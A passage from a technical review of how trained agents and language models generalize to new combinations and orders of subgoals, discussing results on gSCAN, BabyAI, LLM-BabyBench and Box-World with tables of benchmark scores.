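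The table below shows the result expected from each mechanism on the first attempt, assuming the agent perceives the scene correctly and can carry out every step. A decoy is a familiar object or action that is available but does not lead to the goal. The last two columns cover the reward change and the transition change from the example. In both, the agent makes the decisive choice before it reaches the part that changed.

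| Mechanism | New sequence, each step cues the next | New sequence with a decoy | Rewards move between familiar places | Familiar steps lead somewhere new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic chaining | Passes | Fails, or passes by luck | Fails | Fails |
| Goal-conditioned imitation | Often fails if start and goal never shared a trajectory | Often fails for the same reason | Passes if the new goal was a training goal from that start | Fails |
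| TD learning on pooled experience | Passes if the pieces overlap | Passes if the pieces overlap | Fails, unless it learned values for the new goal too | Fails |
| Successor representation | Passes if its usual behaviour already covered the path | Passes on the same condition | Passes on the same condition | Fails |
| TD learning with offline replay | Passes after enough replay | Passes after enough replay | Passes if it replays after the change | Passes if it replays after the change |
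| Search when acting | Passes | Passes if it looks far enough ahead | Passes | Passes once it has learned the new steps |

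## What do the held-out combinations in gSCAN show?

The table above leaves out failures of perception and execution. Neural networks often fail on held-out combinations for one of these reasons, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. gSCAN, a benchmark in which an agent follows short written commands in a small grid, is useful because researchers have studied closely how its agents fail. Early networks often picked the wrong object. Later networks almost always found the right one but still could not walk to it if it lay in a direction left out of training.

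### SCAN, a language without a world

gSCAN stands for "grounded SCAN". Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published the original SCAN in 2018. It pairs commands with lists of actions. In an example from *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), "jump thrice and turn left twice" becomes three jumps and two left turns. The best-known test keeps almost every use of "jump" out of training. The network learns "jump" on its own and commands such as "walk twice", and must then carry out "jump twice". Another test requires longer action sequences than any in training. As *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts, the first networks were almost perfect on randomly chosen commands and very poor on both of these tests.

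Some later systems solve SCAN. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) lists several that infer explicit grammar rules, as well as a large language model that needs only 14 worked examples in its prompt. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy for a system that practised on randomly generated grammars, though it must be given a specification of the grammar. Small networks that learn from SCAN alone can still fail. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), two-layer Transformers (small versions of the architecture behind today's language models) got none of the new "jump" commands right. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) also found very large differences between training runs that varied only in their random seed.

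In SCAN, "walk left" always translates into the same two actions. The task has no objects to find or places to reach, so a network can succeed by turning one string of symbols into another.

### Adding a grid

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) puts the agent in a 6 × 6 grid with objects of four colours, three shapes and four sizes. A typical command is "push the small red square cautiously". The network receives the contents of each cell as symbolic labels, so it doesn't have to recognise anything from pixels. It must output the full sequence of actions, using only walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right.

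Some words change the action sequence considerably. To push an object, the agent must move it as far as it will go. Objects of the two larger sizes are heavy and need two pushes per cell. "Cautiously" means looking both ways before each step, which takes four turns. "While spinning" means turning left four times before each move.

The network learns by imitation from 367,933 demonstrations. Ruis and colleagues score it by exact match, so a single wrong turn makes the whole answer wrong. Their baseline combines a recurrent network for the command with a convolutional network for the grid. Qiu, Hu and colleagues later tried a Transformer with cross-modal attention in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021), which lets the model use the grid when processing the command and vice versa. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for both models.

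| Test | What training left out | Example at test | 2020 baseline | 2021 Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Random | Only the particular grids | A familiar command with the target in a new cell | 97.69 | 99.95 |
| B: Yellow squares | Calling a yellow square "yellow" | "Walk to the yellow square" | 54.96 | 99.90 |
| C: Red squares | Red squares as targets | "Walk to the red square" | 23.51 | 99.25 |
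| D: New direction | Targets south-west of the agent | "Walk to the circle", which is to the south-west | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E: Relative size | Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | "Walk to the small circle", when the others are larger | 35.02 | 99.02 |
| F: Heavy squares | Pushing squares of size 3 | "Push the square", with two pushes per cell | 92.52 | 99.98 |
| G: New adverb | All but one example of "cautiously" | "Push the circle cautiously" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
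| H: New verb and adverb | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | "Pull the square while spinning" | 22.70 | 22.16 |
| I: Length | Sequences of more than 15 actions | A distant target in a 12 × 12 grid | 2.10 | Not tested |

The length test uses its own training set. The "cautiously" test is hardly a recombination test, because the agent must learn the adverb itself from one example. Even with 50 examples, the baseline scored only 4.6%.

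The Transformer needed a lot of training data to get near-perfect scores on five of the tests (A, B, C, E and F). Qiu and colleagues found that most scores fell sharply with less than about 40% of the data (some 144,000 demonstrations), even though the language has fewer than 20 words.

### Finding the wrong object

The tests with yellow and red squares depend on binding, which here means linking a colour and a shape to the same object. To see whether the 2020 baseline found the right object, Ruis and colleagues examined its attention weights, which indicate how much the network draws on each cell when it chooses an action. The target received the most attention in 94% of random items, 0.08% of the failures with yellow squares, and 47% of the failures with red squares.

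Ruis and colleagues concluded that the network had failed to identify the target. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) objected in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* that this explanation fits the red-square results poorly, because the network attended to the correct object in almost half of its failures.

The results are clearer when split by the wording of the command. When the command said only "the square" and the square was red, the baseline succeeded 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from picking an object at random and walking to it. When the command said "the red square", it succeeded 8% of the time, against 17% for a random pick, so naming the colour did not help. The test of relative size gave a similar result. Commands that mentioned a colour, such as "the small red circle", always came with two circles of that colour, and the baseline got 53% of these right. It had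 apparently learned to find circles of the named colour but not to tell which one was small.

In *Think before you act*, Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt (2020) trained the network to predict the target's location before producing any actions, and fed the prediction into the part that chooses the actions. This raised the score to about 87% on yellow squares and 80% on red squares. The relative size score rose only to about 50%, and scores on the tests that require new ways of moving did not improve. The method needs the correct target locations during training, whereas the Transformer of Qiu and colleagues did better without them. When Qiu and colleagues removed the Transformer's cross-modal attention, its scores on yellow and red squares fell to about 32%.

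Ruis and colleagues also tried augmenting the training data by swapping similar phrases. This method reached 79% on red squares, but largely because more than 80,000 of the new examples had a red square as the target, which put the held-out objects back into training.

### Finding the right object and moving wrongly

All agents in gSCAN start facing east, and the demonstrations go horizontally first and then vertically. To reach a target to the north-west, the agent turns left twice, walks, turns right and walks. To reach one to the south-east, it walks, turns right and walks. To reach one to the south-west, it must turn left twice, walk, turn left again and walk. The agent has practised going west and going south, but never going west and then south.

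The 2020 baseline attended to the correct cell in this test. It usually walked all the way west or all the way south and then failed to turn towards the target, so it ended in the right row or column 63% of the time. The Transformer behaved similarly, ending in the right row 45% of the time and the right column 33% of the time, but never in both. In one example from Qiu and colleagues, the blue square was one step west and one step south of the agent. The network turned right, took one step south and stopped.

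With the adverbs, the agent usually reached the target but moved in the wrong way. The Transformer's final position was correct for 98% of the "cautiously" commands, but its full sequence was correct for 0%. For "pull while spinning", the figures were 88% and 22%. Qiu and colleagues concluded that the remaining problem probably had little to do with vision.

Sikarwar and colleagues pointed out that final positions are unreliable evidence, because pushing or pulling an object can take the agent far from the target's original location. In a more convincing experiment, they added the target's correct location to each command. This is an example of oracle substitution, which means replacing one part of the agent's job with the right answer. Not knowing where to go was clearly not the obstacle, because their Transformer still scored 0% on south-west targets and 0% on "cautiously", and its score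 on "pull while spinning" only rose from 22.9% to 23.4%.

The same network already scored at least 99.8% on most of the other gSCAN tests without the hint, so the experiment can't support their further conclusion that finding the target is the main difficulty in those tests.

Several different networks score about 22% on "pull while spinning", and the Transformer's five runs varied by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. This is probably because a fixed share of the items doesn't require the new combination. For instance, if an object has no room to move, the agent only has to walk to it while spinning, which it practised in training.

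### New inputs and new outputs

Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) name the two types of problem in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*. Inductive generalization means producing a familiar output in response to a new combination of inputs. Once the network has identified the red square, it can walk there just as it would walk to a blue one. Productive generalization means producing a new combination of outputs, such as four left turns followed by a pull. This is different from what Kirk and colleagues call "productivity", which refers to greater length. The tests with yellow squares, red squares, relative size and heavy squares are inductive, while the south-west and adverb tests are productive.

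An extension of gSCAN by Qiu and colleagues happens to test both types with the same direction. Its commands describe a target by position relative to another object, as in "a blue square north of a red circle", and the grid contains other objects that fit only part of the description. In one test, the target is south-west of the other object, a relation that was absent from training, although directions such as south, west and south-east were included. The Transformer from 2021 scored 49.5%, and Sikarwar and colleagues' improved version scored 96.5%. The improved architecture could therefore recognise the new relation, yet it scored 0% when the agent itself had to walk south-west.

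ReaSCAN, a harder successor from 2021, uses longer descriptions such as "the blue circle that is in the same row as the small green square". Its tests mostly measure whether a network can find the target. When Sikarwar and colleagues supplied the correct location, their network scored 99.9% on all seven tests of new combinations, compared with an average of 82.2% without it. Better processing of grammar also helps. In *Syntax-Guided Transformers*, Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2023) restricted each word's attention to grammatically connected words and shared parameters across the network's encoder layers. On commands with one more clause than any in training, the score rose from 76% to 93%. On gSCAN, the same method still scored 0% on south-west targets and 24% on "pull while spinning".

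One ReaSCAN test also shows how a held-out combination can be unfair. In training, a command might describe a square "that is in the same row as" a cylinder "and in the same column as" a circle. Both conditions apply to the square. The test replaces "and" with a second "that is", so the second condition applies to the cylinder. Nothing in the training data indicates that the two phrases work differently, and Sikarwar and colleagues' network scored 27%. It had learned a reasonable rule, but not the one the designers intended. After the researchers added suitable examples to the training data, Transformers could handle even deeper chains of clauses.

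### What it took to improve the hard tests

Later methods made progress on the productive tests, usually with considerable help. Among those that learn how to act from demonstrations, most that did well on either "pull while spinning" or south-west targets failed on the other.

| Method | Extra help | Target to the south-west | "Pull while spinning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive decoding | A simulator updates the grid after each action, and starting directions vary | 43.6% | 22% |
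| Separate modules | Correct inputs for each module in training, and 150 invented adverbs | 0% | 76.8% |
| Generated examples | Worked examples in the same grid for each test item | 3% | 80% |
| Ideal examples | Worked examples chosen with knowledge the agent would not have | 50% | 86% |
| Language model with a logic program | Explicit rules for how the grid works | 100% | 100% |

The 2020 network produces the whole action sequence from the first grid. In *Recursive Decoding*, Setzler, Howland and Phillips (2022) kept that network but had it produce one action at a time. After each action, a simulator updates the grid, and the network processes the new grid before producing the next action. They also varied the direction the agent faces at the start. On south-west targets, recursive decoding alone scored 3.1% and varied directions alone scored 0.28%, but together they scored 43.6%.

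Even this figure understates the agent's ability, because exact match counts only one of several valid sequences as correct. When the command asked only for plain walking, the agent reached the target 86% of the time. More than a third of these successes used a different sequence from the demonstration, and in some of them the agent went the wrong way before correcting itself. Recursive decoding raised the score on the length test from 2% to 84% but made no difference to the adverb tests.

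In *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, Ruis and Lake (2022) divided the task among four modules. The first locates the agent and the target, the second produces a route, the third decides how often to push or pull, and the fourth adapts the action sequence to the adverb. They trained the fourth module on 150 invented adverbs as well as the original ones. On "pull while spinning", the modules alone and the extra adverbs alone each scored about 25%, while the two together averaged 76.8%, with large differences between runs.

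The gains may reflect similarity to familiar adverbs more than a general grasp of how adverbs work. With all 150 extra adverbs, the modular network scored 80% on "cautiously" after seeing five examples of it. Ruis and Lake then added only one invented adverb, which meant looking right and then left instead of left and then right, and it accounted for almost all of the improvement. The score on south-west targets stayed at 0%, even though the route module received the positions of the agent and the target as plain numbers.

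Spilsbury and colleagues gave the main network 16 worked examples for each test item. One model writes commands similar to the test command, such as "push the square while spinning", and a second model carries them out in the same grid. The main network uses these examples to work out the answer. When the researchers removed all the examples containing the adverb "while spinning", the score on the new combination fell from 80% to 30%. Removing those containing the verb "pull" lowered it to 21%.

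The network also trained with randomly relabelled actions, so "push" might stand for "pull" in one training step and "walk" in another. Spilsbury and colleagues think this explains the uneven results. Under some relabelling, many ordinary "push while spinning" demonstrations match the pattern of the answer to "pull while spinning". Only 6% of the training data matches the south-west pattern under any relabelling, and almost none matches "cautiously", which stayed at 0% even with ideal examples.

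The only method in the table with perfect scores on both tests does not learn to navigate. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023), a language model translates the command into a formal description and a logic program works out the actions. This method scored 100% on all the tests in the gSCAN table except length, which the researchers did not attempt. A correct model of the grid and a general solver are clearly enough for these scores, but the researchers supplied both.

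### Missing search or an inflexible decoder?

A program that searched over action sequences and correctly predicted the effect of each turn and step would find the south-west route as easily as any other. The score of 0% is some evidence that the networks do not search in this way. But a network could work out the route and then fail to output it, because its decoder, the part that outputs actions, has never produced such a sequence. Ruis and colleagues found that the network attends to the right cell, which is consistent with either explanation.

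The experiment with varied starting directions helps to separate these explanations. An agent that starts facing west and has to go north-east turns left twice, walks, turns left and walks. An agent facing east needs the same sequence to reach a target in the south-west. Training with varied directions therefore included this sequence, yet the network still reached only 0.28% accuracy. So an unfamiliar sequence of actions can't be the whole problem, and the network also failed to connect the sequence with where it leads.

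Setzler and colleagues describe the missing ability as bookkeeping, because a network that produces the whole sequence in advance has to keep track of where the agent would be after each action. On the length test, the original network's answers had the right overall shape 72% of the time, but they often contained too few steps. Its internal state also encoded a count of the actions it had produced so far. A small network trained to read this count was correct to within one action 99.5% of the time, compared with 22% under recursive decoding. The original network seems to have relied on the count, which was of little use for sequences longer than those in training.

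Search requires predicting where one's actions lead, so the south-west failure reveals a gap that would matter for planning. Recursive decoding showed the agent its new position after each action, which removed the need for prediction without filling the gap. Once the agent has walked far enough west, the target is due south, and with varied starting directions it has already practised reaching southern targets while facing west. Each step produces the cue for the next, as in the automatic chaining that Epstein and colleagues proposed for pigeons. This probably also explains why recursive decoding needed the varied directions. If every agent starts facing east, an agent faces west with the target to its south only on the held-out route.

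Even a perfect score on gSCAN would be little evidence of planning beyond a route. Each command specifies a single target and what to do with it, so gSCAN is a stated-order test with one or two subgoals. There are no locked doors or missing keys, and the agent doesn't need to compare routes because it can always walk until it is level with the target, turn and walk the rest of the way. An agent that took an equally short route but went vertically first would lose marks under exact match. The hardest thing to predict is usually how far an object will move before it hits a wall or another object. The only constraint on the order of subgoals is that the agent must reach an object before pushing or pulling it, and that order is the same in every command.

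## What do BabyAI and related gridworlds show about sequences of instructions?

A gSCAN command has one target, while a BabyAI instruction can combine up to four tasks, and the agent may have to cross several rooms and unlock doors to complete them. Agents can learn to follow these instructions quite reliably when training covers the same kinds of mission. Researchers have run far fewer tests on combinations left out of training, and in nearly all of those tests the instruction specifies the order of the tasks.

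### The world and its language

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) builds its levels on MiniGrid, a gridworld where the agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of squares in front of it and cannot see through walls or closed doors. The larger levels have a 3 × 3 grid of rooms, so the agent has to explore and remember what it has found.

The instructions use four kinds of clause: "go to", "pick up", "open" and "put … next to …". The word "and" joins two clauses that the agent can complete in either order. "Then" and "after" fix the order. An instruction can contain only one of these two words, with one or two clauses on each side of it.

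This small grammar generates 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions, almost all of them made by joining clauses together. A description of an object has two possible articles, seven colour options (six colours or none) and five location options (such as "behind you", or none), which makes 70 descriptions for each of the four object types. That gives 280 ways to complete "go to", 210 for "pick up" (which excludes doors), 70 for "open" and 210 × 280 = 58,800 for "put … next to …". The total is C = 59,360 clauses. Each side of a "then" or "after" is either one clause or two joined by "and", so it has S = C + C² forms, about 3.5 billion. A full instruction is either one such side alone or two joined by "then" or "after", which gives S + 2S² instructions.

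The 19 levels differ in which of 13 competencies they require. In the simplest, *GoToObj*, the agent only has to walk to the one object in a room, which it can do without reading the instruction. *BossLevel* requires all 13 competencies.

### Doors that the instruction doesn't mention

One of these competencies is implicit unlocking. In the *Unlock* level, the agent is told to open a particular locked door and has to find the key of the same colour. In *GoToImpUnlock*, it is told only to go to an object, which may be behind a locked door. *BossLevel* also includes such missions.

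These levels leave some of the required steps unstated, but under the standard protocol they don't test recombination. The agent trains on a million demonstrations from the same level, many of which include getting past a locked door, so it can learn that as another routine.

The table gives success rates after such training for the original agent and for an improved one from *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020).

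| Level | What the agent must do | Average steps in a demonstration | 2018 agent | 2020 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GoTo* | Find an object in nine rooms | 57 | 99.4% | 100% |
| *Unlock* | Open a locked door | 82 | 98.4% | 100% |
| *GoToSeq* | Follow a sequence of "go to" clauses | 73 | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| *SynthSeq* | Follow a sequence of any clauses | 82 | 87.7% | 93.9% |
| *GoToImpUnlock* | Find an object, perhaps behind a locked door | 110 | 87.2% | 84.0% |
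| *BossLevel* | All of the above | 84 | 77% | 90.4% |

Hui and colleagues achieved the gain on *BossLevel* by changing how the network processes what it sees, mainly by removing a step that discarded visual detail, and by training each agent until its error stopped falling. They did not give the agent a better way to plan or remember. Much of the original shortfall on the hardest level was therefore probably due to poor perception or too little training.

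The score fell only on *GoToImpUnlock*. The three-point drop could easily be chance, since it comes from one training run and 512 test missions. But the 2020 agent succeeded every time on *GoTo*, the same task without locked doors, so locked doors that the instruction doesn't mention remained difficult even with a million demonstrations. *GoToImpUnlock* missions are also about twice as long, so they require more exploration and memory.

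### What the scripted bot does

The demonstrations come from the BabyAI bot, which keeps its subgoals in a stack, a list where it always works on the top item. The six types of subgoal are opening a door, closing a door, picking something up, dropping it, going next to something, and exploring.

Suppose the instruction is to go to a ball in a locked room. The bot starts with "go next to the ball" on its stack. It hasn't seen the ball, so it adds "explore" on top. Exploring leads it to a locked green door, so it adds subgoals for getting the green key, which may require more exploring or moving a box out of the way. Once it has opened the door and removed the finished subgoals, it resumes looking for the ball. It finds its way to each place by running a shortest-path search over the squares it has seen.

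The bot therefore searches for routes but not for sequences of subgoals. When it meets an obstacle, it applies a fixed rule for dealing with it. This resembles the automatic chaining that Epstein and colleagues proposed for pigeons, except that the bot also remembers unfinished subgoals. The bot can handle new arrangements of doors and keys as long as it has a rule for every obstacle. None of the six subgoals covers looking inside a box, which probably explains why the bot fails *Key In Box*.

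### How much practice the components save

BabyAI is designed to measure sample efficiency, meaning how much training an agent needs. A level counted as solved once an agent reached 99% success. Learning to go to a red ball among grey boxes in a single room took about 8,400 to 12,400 demonstrations, and learning the *GoTo* level took at least 341,000. Reinforcement learning needed even more episodes. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that training with a human teacher would become realistic only if agents needed at most a thousandth as much data.

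BabyAI's pretraining experiments come closest to testing recombination. The *GoTo* level requires exactly the competencies of two simpler levels combined. In *GoToLocal*, the agent finds a named object among others in one room, and in *GoToObjMaze*, it finds the only object in a maze of nine rooms.

| Levels the agent trained on first | Demonstrations it then needed to solve *GoTo* |
|---|---|
| None | 341,000–409,000 |
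| *GoToLocal* | 183,000–216,000 |
| *GoToObjMaze* | 444,000–602,000 |
| Both | 173,000–216,000 |

An agent that could combine the two abilities would have needed few or no extra demonstrations. Practice in the maze alone slowed learning, and it helped very little when added to practice with named objects. However, 99% is a strict criterion, and the pretrained agents may have succeeded on many *GoTo* missions before the extra training.

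### Held-out combinations that others added

BabyAI has no standard split that holds out particular orderings of subgoals. The usual test draws new missions at random from the training level. Some of their instructions will be new, as *LISA* (2022) points out for agents trained on 0.1% to 10% of the data, but no combinations are deliberately excluded from training. Conclusions about recombination therefore depend on tests that other researchers built.

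van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020), in *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, joined "go to" instructions with "before" and "after". An agent that visited the objects in the wrong order failed immediately. After training on these compound instructions, agents succeeded almost every time with two targets and 98% of the time with three.

The test then changed one object's colour or type to something unfamiliar, so it measured recognition rather than the ability to follow a new order. With two targets and both connectors, success fell to 67% for a new colour and 12% for a new type. van der Meer and colleagues also trained a version of the agent to report its current target at every step, which reached 25% with a new type. The success rate alone does not show why this version failed. On the harder levels, it often avoided the familiar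 object, apparently because that object's turn had not come, but ran out of time before reaching the unfamiliar one. It seemed to know the order and fail only to recognise the object.

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) tested a new combination of subgoals in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their environment, BabyAI-Text, describes the agent's view in words, so a language model can choose the actions. They trained Flan-T5, a 780-million-parameter model, on tasks including "pick up A", "put A next to B" and "pick up A then go to B". The new task was "pick up A then pick up B", or a version worded with "after". The trained model succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 7% before training and 5% for random actions.

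This is weak evidence about recombination, because the model had not mastered the two-part tasks in its training. The new task also requires an unstated step that "pick up A then go to B" never did. A MiniGrid agent can carry only one object, so it must put A down before it can pick up B. Memory may have been another obstacle. The model's only record of the past was its last three observations and two actions, so a few steps after putting A down, it would usually have had no evidence that it had finished the first half.

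*FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) modifies BabyAI to test compositional generalization. The original program places the objects first and then picks an instruction to match, so it can't guarantee that every mission needs the skills its level is supposed to test. The modified version, BabyAI-XGen, chooses the instruction first. In one test, the training instructions used "and", "then" or "after" separately, and the test instructions combined several of these connectors.

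An agent that imitated about 12,000 efficient demonstrations per task succeeded 10.0% of the time. When McCallum and colleagues replaced about two thirds of the demonstrations with ones in which a program made random mistakes and a planner corrected them, success rose to 44.4%. They suggest that the agent benefited from seeing the parts of an "and" instruction completed in different orders. The corrections may also have taught it to continue from more positions, which would help when it moved from one task to the next. The benefit did not extend to new combinations of colour and shape, where success was 16.9% before the change and 15.1% after.

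Agents that also received feedback on their actions, as sentences or numerical rewards, scored between 59.1% and 71.9%. The feedback continued during the test and included a signal whenever they completed a subgoal. The environment therefore tracked some of their progress for them, much as the simulator in recursive decoding tracked the agent's position in gSCAN.

### Testing prediction, planning and decomposition separately

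*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a written description of the whole grid and the rules, so they don't need to explore or interpret images. In the *Predict* task, the model must work out where a given list of actions leaves the agent. In *Plan*, it must write a full list of actions that takes the agent to an object. In *Decompose*, it must break a mission into subgoals, which an extended version of the BabyAI bot then carries out.

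The current version of the benchmark tests seven models with default reasoning settings. The table shows first-attempt success for the four strongest of these, though newer models have since overtaken them. The *Decompose* columns count only lists that worked exactly as written.

| Model | *Predict*, 26 or more actions | *Plan*, more than 30 actions | *Decompose*, 1–2 subgoals | *Decompose*, 5–6 subgoals |
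|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 36.4% | 94.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 22.2% | 77.6% | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 13.1% | 92.1% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 6.1% | 90.1% | 6.7% |

The models were much better at predicting the results of a long list of actions than at writing one. *Predict* and *Plan* use different levels, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gap this large is unlikely to be explained by the models not knowing the rules.

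In their written answers, the two Claude models planned by proposing an L-shaped route to the target, checking it for obstacles, shifting it by a row or column if something was in the way, and accepting the first clear route. This is a search by the definition used here, since the models check candidates before choosing one, but they consider only a narrow set and cannot find a route that has to start by going away from the target. This method explains why the successful plans stayed close to the shortest possible length even on large grids, where many more attempts failed.

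In *Decompose*, every model scored 0% on missions that needed ten or more subgoals. When the bot could fill in missing steps, the same models succeeded on 53% to 72% of these missions. The subgoals they listed were usually in a workable order. The steps they left out were mostly opening doors and clearing paths, which BabyAI instructions don't mention. For example, GPT-5.4 included the red door named in one mission but none of the other doors on the route.

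This standard is demanding, since even the bot doesn't list such steps in advance and deals with a closed door only when it gets there. The models also lost marks for leaving out steps that only the bot's conventions required, such as dropping an object after a mission that involved picking it up. The scores show that the models often fail to anticipate obstacles when they write a single plan in advance, but they don't measure how well the models would cope if they met the obstacles one at a time.

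### Controllers that work through a list

Some agents have a separate component that decides which skill to use next. *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh et al., 2017) trained such an agent in a 3D world built with Minecraft. The agent first learned skills such as visiting a pig or picking up a sheep. Its controller then learned to use them to carry out a written list of instructions in order.

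The controller keeps a pointer to one instruction. Whenever it updates, it can move the pointer back one place, leave it or move it forward. It then reads the instruction at the pointer and selects a skill, which signals when it has finished. Knowing when to move on is difficult because an instruction such as "Pick up 3 pig" requires the same skill three times, and the agent gets no reward for completing an individual instruction. Boxes worth a bonus appear at random, and the trained controller would interrupt its current task to deal with a box and then resume where it had stopped.

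After training on lists of four instructions, the agent completed 95% of these lists and 75% of lists of twenty. A list of twenty is as long as five lists of four, so we would expect the agent to complete about 77% (0.95⁵) of the longer lists, which is close to the actual result. This expected rate is a calibrated baseline, the success rate on a combined task predicted from success on its parts. Longer lists gave the agent more chances to make a mistake, but they don't seem to have made each instruction harder. An agent with no separate skills completed 1% of the short lists and none of the long ones.

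With unfamiliar instructions in the list, success on twenty was 56%. Some of these paired a known action with an object it had not been used on. To prepare the agent for such pairs, Oh and colleagues trained its internal representation φ of each task so that

φ(visit X) − φ(visit Y) ≈ φ(pick up X) − φ(pick up Y)

Changing the object should have the same effect whatever the action. In a separate test of single tasks, this requirement raised success on new pairs of action and object from 34.8% to 99.5%.

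A controller can also choose the right skill and still fail when it switches from one skill to the next. *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small racing car that learns to drive each type of track segment separately. The car may finish a bend facing a wall, where the skill for the next segment has never had to start. The paper's remedy is to train the skills against an opponent that picks the next segment. The car's reward depends on how well it would do on the worst possible next segment, so it learns to leave each bend in a position that suits any of them. The opponent chooses the order of segments during training, and whoever builds the track chooses it afterwards.

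### Tasks written in temporal logic

Another line of work replaces English with linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen over time. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) tests agents on formulas that did not occur in training, including longer sequences and stricter safety conditions. One of them is

¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f))))

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". The agent must avoid a until it reaches b, then avoid c until it reaches d, then avoid e until it reaches f. The formula fixes the order b, d, f as firmly as a numbered list would.

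Other formulas leave some choice, such as one that only requires the agent to reach a and d eventually, in either order. But the network doesn't necessarily search over the possible orders itself. *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach that turns the task into a graph, with subgoals as points and a separately trained skill for each connection. An algorithm then selects the path with the best chance of success. If this agent picks a good order, it is because that algorithm compared the alternatives.

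In their own method, the agent learns part of this choice. One task is to reach a goal through either of two intermediate regions, and the better region depends on where the agent starts. The system learns a rule that picks the region based on the starting position. The choices are sensible, but they come from this stored rule, and the agent doesn't compare routes when it acts.

### What following a given order can show

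An agent that carries out a new list of instructions must keep track of its progress and start each skill from wherever the last one ended. Neither is trivial, since the agent without separate skills failed on lists of only four instructions. But a simple loop through the list would also pass, so success is little evidence that the agent searches for an order. This is still true when an instruction contains the word "after", because the agent then has to do the second part of the sentence first, which requires understanding grammar but not working out which steps depend on which.

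BabyAI's existing levels could support a more informative test. *SynthSeq* includes locked doors only when the instruction is to open them, so researchers could train an agent there and test it on *BossLevel* missions where the instruction doesn't mention a locked door that blocks the way. The agent would have practised finding keys, but it would have to work out that it needed one. It could still pass by following the rule "fetch a key for any locked door", unless some of the locked doors led nowhere useful.

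## Can trained agents work out an order that nobody states?

In the puzzle Box-World, the agent sees scattered keys and locked boxes and has to find the one sequence that leads to a gem. Some locks lead nowhere useful, and opening one loses the level. Some agents find the right sequence reliably, even when it is longer than any they trained on. In most later tests that leave the order unstated, however, the agent either gets help finding it or can rely on a rule that always works.

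### How Box-World works

*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the puzzle. The agent moves around a 12 × 12 grid of pixels. A coloured pixel on its own is a loose key, which the agent picks up by walking over it. Two coloured pixels side by side are a box. The right pixel is the lock, which opens only with a key of the same colour, and the left pixel shows what is inside, usually another key. One box holds a white gem, and the agent solves the level by collecting it.

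Each key works only once. In the example level below, an arrow means that the key on its left opens a box containing the item on its right.

- blue → orange → green → gem
- blue → pink → purple → yellow

The agent starts by picking up the loose blue key. Two boxes have blue locks, one with an orange key inside and one with a pink key. The orange key leads to the green key and then the gem. The pink key leads to the purple key and then the yellow key, which opens nothing. If the agent uses its only blue key on the box with the pink key, it can no longer reach the gem.

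A program generates a new tree of boxes for every level and places the boxes at random, so their positions give no clue to the order. The agent earns 1 point for each correct box and 10 for the gem. It loses 1 point for a wrong box, and the level ends at once. The training levels had a correct chain of one to four boxes and up to four wrong branches. Every wrong branch was one box long in one version of the task and three boxes long in the other. An agent that moved at random solved 2.3% of the levels with a one-box correct chain and none of those with a four-box chain.

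Zambaldi and colleagues compared two agents. Both processed the pixels with convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring positions. The relational agent then used attention, which compares every position with every other. The control agent used more convolutional layers instead. Neither agent received further training before the tests in the last four rows.

| Levels | Relational agent | Control agent |
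|---|---|---|
| 1–4 boxes, as in training | Over 98% | Under 75% |
| 6 boxes | Over 88% | 5% |
| 8 boxes | Over 88% | 0% |
| 10 boxes | Over 88% | 0% |
| Key-lock combinations never needed in training | 97% | 13% |

Longer chains gave the relational agent more chances to make a mistake but hardly made each choice harder. Its results on long chains are close to what we would expect from its accuracy at the training lengths. If the four training lengths were equally common, the average level had 2.5 boxes, and 98% success implies that the agent got each box right about 99.2% of the time. At that rate it would complete about 92% of ten-box chains.

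However, an agent doesn't necessarily need to look ten boxes ahead to solve a ten-box chain. If every wrong branch is at most three boxes long, as in training, the agent can reject one by following its keys for up to three boxes until it finds a key that opens nothing, however long the correct chain is. When wrong branches have only one box, the agent only has to avoid any box whose key opens nothing. This fits Zambaldi and colleagues' finding that one round of attention was enough for the short branches, while the long ones needed more. Lengthening the wrong branches would therefore test foresight better than lengthening the correct chain.

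The "new" combinations of key and lock had appeared in training, but only on wrong branches, so an agent that judged boxes by their colours could have learned to avoid them. This makes the relational agent's 97% more impressive, because it had to choose boxes that had never been the right choice. It also makes the control agent's 13% harder to interpret, because that agent may have learned to avoid them.

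### Forward and backward branching

The example level has forward branching, which means one key can fit several locks. Zambaldi and colleagues also trained agents on levels with backward branching, where each key fits only one lock but several boxes can contain a key of the same colour.

- blue → orange → green → gem
- purple → green

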